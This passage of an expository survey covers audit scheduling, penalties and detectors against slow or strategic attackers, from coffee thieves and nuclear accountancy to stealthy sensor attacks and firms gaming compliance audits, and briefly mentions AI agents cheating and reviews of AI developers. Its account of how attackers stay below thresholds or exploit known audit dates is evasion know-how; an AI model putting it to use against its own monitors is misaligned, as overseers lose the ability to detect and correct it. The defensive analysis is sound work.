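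*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an agency that pays benefits based on what people report and announces an audit probability for each possible report. The paper assumes that when several equilibria are possible, claimants settle on the worst one for the agency. People entitled to less than a certain level then lie, and everyone above it tells the truth. The agency can get very close to the best result by never auditing reports below that level and auditing the others at random. It sets the audit probabilities so that the most attractive lies are worth no more than it intends.

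One of their examples shows why the monitor needs a safety margin. Half of the claimants are entitled to 1 and half to 2, and a false claim to 2 costs the claimant 4 if the agency audits it. If the agency audits with probability p, a claimant entitled to 1 gets 2 − 4p on average by lying, so telling the truth pays more once p exceeds 25%. With an audit cost of 1 and the example's other values, the agency's average payoff is almost 1.875 if p is slightly above 25%. At exactly 25%, these claimants are indifferent, and if they choose to lie, the payoff drops to 0.25. In von Stengel's inspection game, by contrast, an indifferent attacker obeys in equilibrium.

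Das and colleagues also let the agency set its audit rates after seeing how many people made each claim. This did no better than fixed rates, provided that a technical condition holds and no single claimant can affect the overall numbers. The second condition fails for a coffee thief, because one thief can change all the readings that the grocer sees.

### Choosing when to audit

Whether a monitor should announce its audits depends first on whether it can run enough of them. In *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, Lazear (2006) compares the problem to policing a road. Drivers slow down at a given spot only if they think police are likely enough to be there, and a patrol sees only what drivers do while it is there.

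Suppose a driver gains 1 by speeding over a mile of road and is fined 5 if police are watching that mile, so a 20% chance of police is enough to deter speeding. On a 100-mile road, 25 patrols in secret positions create a 25% chance of police on every mile, and all drivers obey. If the police announced the positions, drivers would obey on only 25 miles. With 10 patrols, secret positions create only a 10% chance on every mile and deter nobody, while announced positions deter speeding on 10 miles. Lazear similarly concludes that a school should tell students exactly what a test will cover if they find learning very hard.

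The police can do better still by announcing that all 10 patrols are somewhere on a particular 50-mile stretch, which raises the chance there to 20% and protects all 50 miles. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd (2005) use this kind of reasoning in *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* to explain why police sometimes concentrate their efforts for short periods. They show that random crackdowns can be part of the best strategy even for police who only want to minimise crime.

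*Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a monitor that must keep a firm working hard at all times. The monitor commits to an inspection schedule in advance. The firm's quality is either high or low and can change at any time, and effort makes high quality more likely. Inspections reveal the current quality to the public, and the firm profits from a good reputation.

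Effort now is worthwhile only if the next inspection comes before its effect wears off. Let r be the rate at which the firm discounts future income, λ the rate at which quality can change, and k the cost of effort relative to the income from a perfect reputation. The firm keeps working if, at every moment, the average value of

e^(−(r+λ) × time to the next inspection)

is at least q = k(r+λ)/λ. With fixed dates, the firm is most tempted to slack off right after an inspection, so the monitor has to choose an interval short enough to prevent this. As the next date approaches, the incentive becomes stronger than necessary. With random inspections at a constant rate, the incentive can be exactly strong enough all the time.

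For example, if r = 0.1 and λ = 0.9 per year and k = 0.45, then q = 0.5. Fixed inspections can then be at most 8.3 months apart, while random ones can be 12 months apart on average. A monitor that only wants to keep the firm working therefore needs about 30% fewer inspections if it randomises.

Fixed dates are better in this model if the monitor mainly wants information. Random timing sometimes puts an inspection soon after the last one, when quality has hardly had time to change and the monitor learns little. If information is valuable and inspections are cheap enough, the monitor inspects so often that the firm has enough incentive anyway, and a regular schedule is best. When information and incentives both matter, the best policy can be to wait for a period after each inspection, then inspect with some probability on a set date, and after that inspect at random at a constant rate. Even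 a monitor that doesn't value information should use fixed dates if it is very impatient, with a discount rate above r + λ.

Predictable monitoring works better in Lazear's model when monitoring is expensive, and in the model of Varas and colleagues when it is cheap. These results are compatible because predictability serves a different purpose in each model. Lazear's monitor can't afford to deter everyone, so it uses predictability to protect what it can. In the model of Varas and colleagues, the monitor can easily deter everyone and is free to choose the monitoring dates that give it the most information.

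In *Should the Timing of Inspections be Predictable?*, Ball and Knoepfle show that the advantage of random timing also depends on what evidence an inspection finds. In their basic model, an inspection shows whether a worker has ever shirked, and a worker who fails loses the job. Good behaviour just before an inspection therefore can't hide earlier misconduct. If shirking has no effect on how long the project would otherwise last, the best fixed and random schedules cost the same.

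Whether fixed or random inspections are better depends on how misconduct affects the chance that the project ends early. An entrepreneur who diverts an investor's money delays the breakthrough that would complete the project, and so is likely to still be there on a distant inspection date. Fixed dates are the cheapest deterrent in this case. A bank that neglects its risks may collapse before the next inspection, so a distant inspection does little to deter it. The best policy is then to inspect at random at a constant rate, so that an inspection may always come soon. In one example of this second kind, the formulas imply that the best fixed schedule costs about 32% more than the best random one.

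A thief who faces a threshold test is closer to the careless bank, because stealing makes an alarm more likely to stop the thief early. This reasoning favours random audits alongside a threshold test. The advantage is small against a very slow thief, who hardly affects the chance of an alarm.

When inspections are imperfect, the best timing also depends on how quickly evidence of shirking appears and disappears. If the evidence builds up gradually, a worker who has just passed an inspection would probably pass another the next day, so the monitor should space inspections out. Fixed dates can then be best even for a task like the bank's, but if the danger of collapse is great enough, the best policy is again a quiet period followed by partly random timing. If the evidence disappears quickly once the worker behaves well, random timing is better, because predictable inspections let the worker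 clean up just beforehand.

Self-reporting can also favour a fixed schedule. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies a monitor who wants a firm to comply with a rule and voluntarily report any lapse. Inspections then mainly check whether the firm's reports are true, and periodic inspections on predictable dates achieve the highest possible compliance.

### Costs, leaks and audits that stop

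The cost of audits is a serious objection because their benefit grows more slowly than their frequency. In the coffee example, the lowest risk per unit of harm that the thief can achieve rises only with the square root of the search rate. For the same reason, searching less often reduces protection less than proportionally, which helps a monitor with a small budget. Cutting the searches by 90%, to one in 10,000 nights, raises the thief's best chance of stealing 100 kg from 13.5% to 53%, whereas without any searches it would approach 100%.

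Leaks weaken audits in the same gradual way, as long as some dates remain secret. A thief who knows a search is coming can leave the coffee alone that night. If the thief learns three quarters of the dates in advance, the effective search rate falls to a quarter, and the thief's best chance of success rises to 37%. If the thief learns all of them, searches that can detect only that night's theft are useless. Searches that can detect traces of earlier thefts still help unless the thief has time to remove the traces.

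A predictable schedule for outside reviews of AI developers could similarly give a developer time to select documents or influence how staff behave, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). The paper lists unannounced random checks as one option, to be used alone or with periodic reviews and reviews after important changes.

Keeping audit dates secret is not enough if an attacker can guess them from past ones. In *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, Gandhi, Olenski and Shi found that US nursing homes reduce their effort after an unannounced inspection and increase it as the next one approaches. Random audits at a constant rate avoid this problem because knowing every past date doesn't help anyone predict the next.

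The hardest problem is that a successful audit programme finds almost nothing. In the one-round inspection game, a monitor who hasn't committed to a search rate then searches less, and violations return. Cutoff rules are an extreme case because they audit only people who have no reason to lie. Pollrich (2017) points out in *Mediated audits* that once the auditor has learned what a report reveals, a costly audit may no longer be in its interest. Random rules are also hard to enforce, because an outsider can't easily tell whether an auditor skipped an audit or the random draw didn't call for one. A missed audit is obvious on a fixed schedule, so a fixed schedule may work better in practice if nobody can hold the monitor to a random one.

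A monitor that watches many people or firms can make its promise to audit easier to check. Varas and colleagues suggest committing to inspect a certain fraction of firms in every period, so outsiders can count the inspections while each firm remains uncertain whether it will be inspected. The monitor can also delegate audits to someone with different incentives. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, shows that a government can do as well as under full commitment by handing audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly observable totals. The government cannot match that result by keeping control of the audits and making promises about the same totals.

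Random audits are also easier to sustain if the monitor needs them for another purpose. In the 1980s, according to the Caltech article, the US tax authority carried out 50,000 random audits every two or three years and used the results to build a secret formula for scoring all other returns. High-scoring returns were the most likely to be audited. Even if the random audits caught few cheats, the authority needed them to keep its formula up to date.

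## When penalties deter a gradual attacker

Searching bags deters a thief only if getting caught costs the thief something. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an economic analysis first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from other uses of their time. Let g be the gain from the offence, q the chance of getting caught, and F the penalty in money or its equivalent. The offender keeps g either way, so the expected benefit is

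q·U(g − F) + (1 − q)·U(g),

where U(x) is the value the offender places on receiving x. For someone indifferent to risk, this is simply g − qF, and the penalty deters the offence if qF is greater than g.

A 10% chance of a fine of 1,000 and a 50% chance of a fine of 200 both cost 100 on average, but someone who enjoys risk minds the second more. Becker points out that if certain punishment deters better than severe punishment, as is commonly believed, then offenders must like risk. If they are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy in Becker's model is to catch very few offenders and punish them very harshly, because detection costs money and raising a fine costs society almost nothing.

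The condition describes a single decision, but a gradual attacker decides again every night. It may therefore be less useful than it sounds to a monitor who can rarely catch a slow attacker.

### Penalties that grow with the theft

Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, objected that very harsh penalties for small offences leave nothing to deter larger ones. A thief who would lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Such penalties lack what Stigler called marginal deterrence, which requires the expected penalty to rise with the size of the offence, so that each further step adds more to the penalty than to the offender's gain.

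The earlier coffee thief example shows what this means for an attacker who can stop at any time. Random searches and a threshold test together give a detection chance of 0.001 + 0.1 × pace² per night. The thief steals the most before detection, 50 kg on average, at a pace of 0.1 kg a night. If the searches and the test detect only that night's theft, stealing at this pace brings in 0.1 kg a night at a 0.2% risk of the penalty. This is worthwhile as long as the penalty is equivalent to losing less than 50 kg of coffee.

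| Penalty for a caught thief | What the thief does | Average amount stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 40, whatever the amount | Steals until caught | 50 kg |
| 60, whatever the amount | Never starts | 0 |
| 2 per kg stolen so far | Stops at 25 kg | 20 kg |
| 20, plus 1 per kg stolen so far | Stops at 30 kg | 23 kg |
| 500 per kg stolen that night | Slows to 0.05 kg a night, steals until caught | 40 kg |

With a flat penalty of 40, the thief faces the same choice every night and never has a reason to stop. A penalty that grows with the total stolen gives the thief a reason to stop, because there is more to lose each night. But it prevents the first theft only if it starts high enough.

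The penalty in the last row deters poorly, although it looks severe. Because it is based only on the amount stolen on the night the thief is caught, it rewards slowing down, which undoes the main advantage of random searches. It would have to be 1,000 times the amount found to deter theft at every pace. To deter a slow thief, the grocer needs either a fixed penalty for any theft or a way to prove the earlier thefts.

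Treating small offences leniently can still make sense. Mookherjee and Png (1994), in *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law*, found that for less harmful acts the expected penalty should rise more slowly than the harm, and that some very minor acts should be legal. But a patient attacker could repeat a legal act every day, so such a rule also needs a limit on total harm.

### Slices too small to punish

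Punishment can also hurt the monitor. Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, part of a 1966 book on military threats, that many territories are not worth a war, so a threat to fight over one of them can sound like a bluff. An aggressor can exploit this by taking several such territories one at a time.

This method is known as salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the name to the Hungarian communist leader Mátyás Rákosi, who claimed in the late 1940s to have cut off pieces of rival parties like slices of salami. *Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes, describes a hypothetical Soviet takeover of West Berlin in which no step is clearly an invasion. After some border clashes, the Soviets send a division to keep things calm. They then close the corridor to West Berlin, and East Germany offers to supply the city instead.

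This attacker acts in full view, unlike the coffee thief, whose thefts are hard to tell apart from till errors. Better measurements don't help here, because the monitor already sees every small step and decides each time that it isn't worth a fight.

*Salami Tactics* models a state that decides whether to seize something and a rival that then accepts the loss or retaliates. The rival accepts if retaliating would hurt it more than losing the present and future influence that retaliation could save. A seizure is therefore most attractive when retaliation would do the rival serious harm, the seizure is easy and hard to reverse, the rival doesn't fear further losses, and the attacker expects further gains.

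Suppose an attacker can take ten slices, each worth 1, from a rival. The rival loses 5 by retaliating, but recovers the latest slice and protects the rest. A rival who considers each slice by itself never retaliates and loses all ten. One who knows that the attacker wants everything should retaliate at the first slice, which saves 10. By the seventh slice, retaliation would save only 4, so an attacker who gets that far is safe from it.

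When the attacker takes the first slice, the rival usually doesn't know how far the attacker will go. If the chance that the attacker wants everything is x, retaliation saves the rival 1 + 9x on average, which exceeds the cost of 5 only if x is above 44%. The attacker therefore has good reason to appear to have limited aims. According to *Salami Tactics*, states do this by citing accepted principles or by blaming a seizure on private citizens. Schelling described another trick, pretending that a trespass was an accident if it meets resistance.

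### What a small violation reveals

Giving way to such an attacker is not always a mistake. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) models a declining state that is unsure whether a rising state's aims are limited, as Britain was in the 1930s. The declining state is stronger if it fights early, but it risks an unnecessary war. In equilibrium, it generally makes a series of concessions.

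A defender's fear of what the attacker will do next can also make its threat credible. In *Fear, Appeasement, and the Effectiveness of Deterrence*, Gurantz and Hirsch (2017) derived conditions under which even a very minor violation serves as a test of the attacker's later intentions. Under those conditions, the defender's threat to respond with war is credible even if the violation matters little in itself and most attackers are not dangerous.

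In the ten-slice example, suppose 10% of attackers want all ten slices and the others want only one. If both kinds take the first slice, the monitor learns nothing from it. Retaliation would save 1.9 on average and cost 5, so the monitor gives way. Now suppose the attackers who want only one slice expect retaliation and decide the slice isn't worth it. The others still take it because it will help them in a fight they already plan. The monitor can then be sure that anyone who takes the first slice wants all ten. Retaliation now saves 10 and still costs 5, so the monitor retaliates, as the attackers expected. Both outcomes are consistent, so which one occurs depends on what the attackers expect.

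A small violation is therefore most informative when someone with limited aims or an innocent explanation would be unlikely to commit it. A forged receipt for a packet of coffee is much stronger evidence than a missing packet, which a till error could explain.

A defender who intends to punish may still do better to wait. In *When to Appease and When to Punish* (Levine and Ohanian, 2024), an attacker can make a small attack and then a larger one. Some attackers make the small attack regardless of the threatened punishment, but a share of them then withdraw. Suppose 20% of attackers are like this and half of them withdraw. The other 80% would gain 0.5 from the small attack and 1 from the large one, so a threatened punishment of 1.5 is enough to deter them. A defender who punishes the small attack has to punish 20% of the time, while one who waits for the large attack deters the same attackers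 but has to punish only 10% of the time.

Here leniency towards the small attack is a sign of strength, but Levine and Ohanian also find an equilibrium in which it is a sign of weakness. If attackers can't tell a strong defender from a weak one, even those who could be deterred make the small attack to find out. Strong defenders punish it at once, while weak ones let it pass and then suffer the large attack.

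The argument for waiting depends on the small attack not being very profitable by itself. It applies better to an attacker who probes an alarm system before a large break-in than to a thief who lives on small thefts.

A monitor with several opponents has a further reason to be lenient. Treisman (2004) argues that fighting one challenger may build a reputation for toughness but also uses up resources needed to deter the others. Not fighting one of them can therefore strengthen deterrence overall.

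### Deterrence after a conviction

Offenders often become more careful after the authorities catch someone else, and then gradually return to their old habits. Dilmé and Garrett (2017), in *Residual Deterrence*, explain this by adding a start-up cost S to the inspection game. The regulator pays S, on top of the cost of each inspection, whenever it resumes inspections after a pause, for instance to hire specialists. Each firm in a series decides once whether to offend and learns about inspections only from convictions.

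Without the start-up cost, the regulator and firms repeat the one-round game, and convictions don't affect later offending. When there is a start-up cost, firms learn from a conviction that the regulator has been inspecting and may well continue, to avoid paying S again later, so they offend less. As time passes without another conviction, firms think it increasingly likely that inspections have stopped, and offending rises to its old level.

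That old level is higher than it would be without a start-up cost. If an inspection costs c, a conviction is worth y to the regulator, and the regulator values the next period at δ times the present one, the usual probability of an offence is

(c + (1 − δ)S)/(y − δS).

With c = 1, y = 10 and δ = 0.99, a start-up cost of 4 raises this probability from 10% to 17%. A conviction still earns the regulator 10, but it also deters the next offenders, so an active inspection team finds little for a while. Offences therefore have to be more common for inspections to be worth starting.

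A higher start-up cost also lengthens the quiet period after a conviction, so a long quiet period can be a sign that the regulator is slow to act. Dilmé and Garrett prove that if the model's time periods are short enough, lowering the start-up cost reduces offending in the long run, even though each conviction then deters for less time.

Another explanation is that people overestimate risks they have recently heard about. Dilmé and Garrett suggest looking at when further convictions occur. If a conviction changes only people's fear and not the inspection rate, further convictions should become rarer just after it. In their own model, convictions can instead become more frequent, because inspections really are more likely.

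A patient attacker can exploit either pattern by waiting for the fear to fade. The firms in this model can't do this because each acts only once.

### Threats that nobody would carry out

The 2011 paper *Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons in Container Freight* modelled whether partial inspection and a severe penalty can together deter terrorists from hiding a nuclear bomb in a shipping container. It found that the defender will probably have to inspect every container unless it imposes severe retaliation on the attackers. *Inspection Games with Local and Global Allocation Bounds* (Deutsch, Golany and colleagues, 2013) summarises the finding as partial inspection deterring attackers in theory but perhaps not in practice.

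If the penalty is only one ninth of the attacker's gain, the defender in the one-round inspection game would have to inspect 90% of containers to deter an attack. Even terrible retaliation may count as a small penalty for terrorists who value a successful attack above almost anything they could lose.

Attackers may also doubt that the defender would impose the penalty. Shan and Zhuang (2014), in *Modeling Credible Retaliation Threats in Deterring the Smuggling of Nuclear Weapons*, extended the model so that the defender decides after a smuggling attempt whether to carry out its threat. They found that the defender can make empty threats in equilibrium if it would lose little reputation by backing down.

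Courts face a milder form of the problem. Becker notes that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. If doubling a penalty halves the chance of conviction, an offender who is indifferent to risk is deterred no more than before.

### Punishing the innocent

Stigler points out that mistaken convictions weaken deterrence, and false alarms do the same in the inspection game. This matters especially with slow attackers, because they are only slightly more likely than honest people to set off an alarm.

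If every alarm leads to the penalty F and a caught attacker also loses the gain g, the condition for deterrence in that game becomes

F > (1 − q)g/(q − α).

where q is the chance that an attacker sets off an alarm and α the chance that an honest party does. In the earlier example of the nuclear plant, with α = 5%, false accusations raise the required penalty from a little over twice the gain to 2.7 times for the yearly test, and from about 7 times to 12.6 times for the monthly tests. With the monthly tests, an honest operator would lose 63% of g a year on average through false accusations. As q approaches α, no finite penalty is enough.

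In *The Cost of Antitrust Deterrence*, Block and Sidak apply this reasoning to price-fixing. They reject enormous penalties with a tiny chance of enforcement because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake efficient business practices for collusion. A monitor can reduce the risk of mistaken punishment by treating an alarm as grounds for a search and punishing only what the search proves. Against a slow thief, this again requires evidence that doesn't shrink as the thief slows down.

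### Attackers with nothing left to lose

A penalty can deter newcomers without giving someone who has already begun a reason to stop. This happens in the coffee thief example, with its flat penalty of 60, if random searches can also find traces of earlier thefts. A newcomer who starts stealing can expect to take 50 kg and then pay 60, a loss of 10, and so doesn't start. A thief who has already stolen and plans to stay in the job will sooner or later pay the 60 anyway. He loses an average of 60 from now on if he stops, but only 10 if he continues at 0.1 kg a night. Raising the penalty doesn't help, because it makes both choices worse by the same amount.

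A lower penalty for confessing helps. If a thief can confess and pay 5, confessing is better for them than continuing, and newcomers still have no reason to start. This works only if the penalty for getting caught exceeds the penalty for confessing by more than 50.

The same difficulty arises when someone stands to lose by staying honest. A trader who will be ruined unless a hidden loss disappears may take a risk that would make no sense for a colleague in good standing. In Becker's terms, the penalty must outweigh both any gain from the offence and the ruin it might avert.

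### A rising risk and the final strike

A higher risk of detection can make an attacker act sooner. Stigler observes that repeated offences add up to a high chance of arrest. If each offence carries a 5% chance of arrest, someone who commits twenty has a 64% chance of being arrested at least once. The police also learn an offender's habits. Both effects favour a few attempts to steal very large sums.

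An attacker who is building up to one large theft faces a similar choice. Suppose each month of preparation adds 1 to what the theft will bring but carries a fixed risk h of discovery, which ruins the plan and brings a penalty F. An attacker who completes the theft escapes punishment. If the theft would bring V now, another month of preparation is worthwhile if h(V + 1 + F) is less than 1.

| Monthly risk of discovery | Penalty for preparing | Attacker strikes after | Chance that the strike happens | Average amount stolen |
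|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 19 months | 38% | 7.2 |
| 10% | 0 | 9 months | 39% | 3.5 |
| 5% | 10 | 9 months | 63% | 5.7 |
| 5% | 20 | Never begins | 0% | 0 |

Doubling the risk makes the attacker strike ten months earlier and halves the average amount stolen, but it barely changes the chance of a strike. A moderate penalty for preparing makes a strike much more likely, because it gives the attacker a reason to finish quickly. If an early strike would damage the victim as much as a late one, this penalty does more harm than good. A heavier penalty prevents the attack.

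An attacker who has already prepared for a year and learns that the monthly risk has risen from 5% to 10% will strike at once. A monitor who plans to tighten its checks should therefore block the most damaging actions first, or make the change before attackers have had time to prepare.

### How far to rely on deterrence

The best argument for penalties is that they can make up for weaknesses in detection. Doubling the lowest risk of being caught that a slow thief can achieve takes four times as many random searches, but doubling the penalty has the same effect on a risk-neutral thief's decision. A penalty can also discourage a single irreversible act that no alarm could stop in time. An effective threat costs little to enforce because the monitor rarely has to carry it out, but the monitor still has to pay for enough inspections to keep the threat believable. If it hasn't committed to those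 inspections, a heavier penalty mainly leads it to inspect less.

Deterrence requires an attacker who has something to lose and weighs that loss. Becker meant his analysis to cover every kind of violation, so it should apply to a person who misuses an AI service much as it does to a tax evader. It is less clear what would count as a loss for an AI system. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* builds penalties into its AI systems' payoffs, but only experiments can show whether AI agents stop cheating when a monitor rejects the result.

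As in the one-round game, deterrence depends on what the attacker believes. With a penalty of 60 and one search in 1,000 nights, a well-informed coffee thief never starts. A thief who thinks the grocer searches only half as often expects to take 71 kg before getting caught, and so starts stealing. The searches and the threshold test eventually catch this thief, who by then has taken about 47 kg on average.

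## Simulations of slow attackers against particular detectors

Exact formulas rarely exist when instruments have lasting biases or an attacker can alter the readings, so researchers test detectors in numerical models and on working equipment.

### A model reprocessing plant

In 1985, Avenhaus and colleagues compared several tests on a model plant that reprocesses 1,000 tonnes of nuclear fuel a year, containing 10 tonnes of plutonium. Inspectors draw up a balance every five working days, 60 times in all. The error in one balance has a standard deviation of 4 kg. But nobody recalibrates the instruments, so their biases add up, and the error in the sum of all 60 balances has a standard deviation of 154 kg.

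Two of the tests use the raw balances. One checks the sum so far after every period, and the other is a running-total test with an allowance of zero. For three more tests, the monitor first corrects each balance by subtracting the value predicted from earlier balances. If a scale makes every balance 2 kg too high, the correction gradually removes this error. These three are a single-reading test, a running-total test and a "power one" test, which compares a sum with a threshold that rises to limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

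The table shows the probability of detecting a theft within the 60 periods. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm over those periods.

| Theft | Raw: sum so far | Raw: running total | Corrected: single readings | Corrected: running total | Corrected: power one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 kg over periods 1–40 | 12% | 9% | 39% | over 99% | 79% |
| 50 kg over periods 21–60 | 6% | 9% | 31% | over 99% | over 99% |
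| 50 kg in two blocks of six periods | 9% | 9% | over 99% | over 99% | 98% |
| 50 kg in every fifth period, eight times | 9% | 9% | 55% | over 99% | 90% |
| 50 kg spread over all 60 periods | 9% | 9% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 500 kg spread over all 60 periods | 90% | 94% | 22% | 26% | 50% |

The corrected running total looks almost perfect except when the attacker steals in every period, because the correction cannot distinguish a constant theft from a constant bias and subtracts both. For the same reason, the corrected tests miss the theft over periods 1–40 while it is going on. They raise an alarm only after it stops, because the balances then suddenly change. On average, the running total's alarm comes in period 50, about ten working weeks after the last theft. An attacker who continued to the end with smaller amounts would have a 95% chance of escaping.

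The corrected tests are sensitive to abrupt thefts and detect them quickly. With the two blocks of six periods, they raise an alarm an average of two to five periods after the first loss.

The last two rows agree with the theorem that a test on the sum gives the best guarantee. Against an evenly spread theft, which is close to the attacker's best pattern, this test would detect 50 kg about 9% of the time and 500 kg about 94% of the time. Checking the sum after every balance, rather than only at the end, can raise an alarm earlier but lowers these probabilities by less than 10 percentage points.

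Avenhaus and colleagues recommend combining a test on the raw sum with one on the corrected balances, and dividing the permitted false alarms between them. This covers most of the patterns they studied, but no test detects a 50 kg theft spread evenly more than about 9% of the time. Inspectors would gain far more by recalibrating the instruments after every balance. This would reduce the standard deviation of the sum from 154 kg to 21 kg, and a test on the sum would then detect a 50 kg theft about 78% of the time.

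No test performed best in every case because the correction that helps detect a changing theft also hides a constant one. The study uses idealised data, as does *Sequential test procedures for near-real-time accountancy*, a related comparison of detection times. The 1985 model also assumes that the plant runs steadily and that its operator reports honest figures.

### Attackers who control the readings

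In a water plant or a power grid, software reads sensors and operates pumps, valves and generators. A detector can predict each sensor reading from a physical model and compare the prediction with the actual reading. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, assume that the attacker knows the model, the test and the threshold, and never triggers an alarm. Every detector has a detection rate of zero against such an attacker, so they instead measure the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attack can cause, and plot it against the false-alarm interval γ.

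This measure shows why memory helps a detector. A single-reading test lets an attacker who controls a sensor shift every reading by as much as the threshold. With a running total, the attacker can use up the threshold only once, after which each reading can deviate by no more than the allowance k. Raising the threshold to avoid false alarms therefore relaxes the long-run limit for a single-reading test but not for a running total.

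Urbina and colleagues checked this on a room-sized water treatment plant. One of its tanks overflows if the true level is 0.3 m higher than the reported level when the inlet should close. They ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. With single-reading tests, the attacks could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was so low that false alarms were very frequent. With a running total, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes prevented a spill.

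The running total also did better on data from a large American water facility with more than 100 controllers. It did better in simulations of a power grid too, except at extremely low thresholds, which caused a false alarm every few seconds.

The quality of the physical model mattered too. In the grid simulations, a model that included the control commands held the deviation to about a tenth of what a model based only on past readings allowed. In another part of the water plant, an attacker needed more than five minutes to make the water dangerously acidic when the detector used the best model, and less than three minutes when it used either of the two simpler ones. No model could prevent this if the attack lasted long enough.

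A controller can sometimes limit harm without the attacker being detected. In the grid simulations, a controller that responds to accumulated error gradually cancelled the effect of a tampered actuator, the device that carries out commands. An attack could still cause a brief deviation, which may be enough to damage a generator. The controller did not cancel the effect of false sensor readings.

The false-alarm intervals in these experiments range from seconds to about three hours. An operator who wants no more than one false alarm a month would need much higher thresholds, and the experiments don't show directly how the detectors would perform at those thresholds. An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator can make all the readings match the model, so no threshold helps.

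### Later tests of the same idea

The advantage of a running total over a single-reading test can be modest. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* derives limits on how far an undetected attacker can push the estimated state of a machine under each test. Both tests use the squared size of the errors. If the single-reading test has a threshold of α and the running total has an allowance of b, the long-run limit under the single-reading test is √(α/b) times the limit under the running total. In a simulated chemical reactor with false alarms on 2% of readings, α = 9.83 and b = 6, so the ratio is only 1.28. With false alarms on one reading in 10,000 and the same allowance, the formula gives about 1.9, so the running total helps more when false alarms have to be rare.

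These limits exist only if the machine is stable. In an unstable machine, small errors grow by themselves, and an undetected attack can cause an unlimited deviation with either test. The paper also assumes that the attacker knows the current value of the running total. To calculate it, the attacker needs every reading since the last reset, and the limits don't account for the advantage this gives the monitor.

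*Simulation and Real-World Evaluation of Attack Detection Schemes* (Porter, Joshi and colleagues, 2018) compared four detectors in simulation and on a wheeled robot following a path. One detector adds a small secret random signal to the robot's commands and checks whether the signal shows up in the sensor readings. This detector allowed about as much undetected deviation as the others, but it caught attacks that they missed, because an attacker who doesn't know the signal can't imitate its effects.

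Other researchers have tried to make steady pressure harder to apply. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds a check that the errors look random, which prevents an attacker from always pushing in the same direction. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) studies a monitor who switches the threshold at random. Even a small chance of a low threshold leads attackers to choose less harmful attacks, because they want to stay undetected whichever threshold applies. Unlike most of this work, the 2021 paper solves for an equilibrium, but it assumes the attacker cannot watch the switching before acting.

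The basic problem remains. Anand, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems*, still treat an undetected attacker who knows the whole system as the standard worst case. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) lists slow sensor drift and fixed thresholds among the weaknesses of classical methods.

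### Twelve rounds of audits

A company that reports on its own performance can choose what to report and how much evidence to provide. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulate a firm that reports a score between 0 and 1 in each of 12 rounds. The rounds represent six years of half-yearly reports under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates large online platforms. In an audit, the auditor learns the true score and flags the report if the gap is larger than

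1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the reported score and n is the number of cases behind it. For p = 0.5, the auditor tolerates a gap of 0.031 with 1,000 cases and 0.098 with 100.

The firm follows one of five strategies:

- reporting the score from two rounds earlier
- adding 0.05 to every score
- reporting the highest of five estimates
- cutting the sample from 1,000 to 100 when the score is below 0.40, and adding 0.05
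- adding 0.05 only in rounds without an audit

Burnat and Davidson prove a short lemma about auditors who fix their schedule in advance and use only the rule above. If the auditor skips even one round, a firm that knows the schedule can misreport in that round without ever being caught. Even if the auditor checks every round, the firm can still exaggerate by any amount between 0.031 and 0.098, which the rule allows with a sample of 100 cases but would not allow with 1,000.

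The table shows how many rounds pass before detection under each policy, averaged over 30 runs. In the last column, the true score starts at 0.30, so the firm uses the small sample.

| Audit policy | Always adds 0.05 | Adds 0.05 only between audits | Small sample, adds 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One audit | 5.0 | Never | Never |
| Every third round | 2.0 | Never | Never |
| Four random rounds, dates disclosed | 1.3 | Never | Never |
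| Every third round, at least 500 cases required | 2.0 | Never | 2.0 |
| Two scheduled audits, then every round after a suspicious gap | 4.0 | Never | Never |

Random dates don't help if the firm knows them. When Burnat and Davidson kept the four dates secret, in all 30 runs they caught a firm that always exaggerates, after 1.3 rounds on average. A firm that guessed four dates and reported honestly on those was also caught every time, after 2.1 rounds. Such a firm escapes only if it guesses all four dates correctly, a 1 in 495 chance.

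A firm that exaggerates in only one randomly chosen round would escape detection under the secret schedule two times in three, though it would gain only an eighth as much as a firm that exaggerates in eight rounds. The benchmark doesn't include this strategy, so its perfect detection rate applies only to firms that cheat most of the time.

Requiring a minimum sample size catches the firm with the small sample at the first audit, but it also flags honest firms that really have few cases. Escalation works well against constant exaggeration because the auditor checks every remaining round after the first suspicious gap. The firm then exaggerates in only four unaudited rounds, compared with eight under the three-round schedule. Escalation fails against a firm that reports honestly in the scheduled audit rounds, because the auditor never sees a suspicious gap. With the small sample, the gap of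 0.05 triggers extra audits, but the auditor accepts the report each time because the gap is within the tolerance of 0.098.

A test with memory could solve this last problem. If the auditor averaged the gaps from 12 audits of 100 cases each, the tolerance would fall from 0.098 to about 0.028, and a constant exaggeration of 0.05 would be detectable. The second loophole in the lemma therefore depends on judging each report separately. None of the five policies uses a running total, although the earlier work on industrial systems suggests that one would help here.

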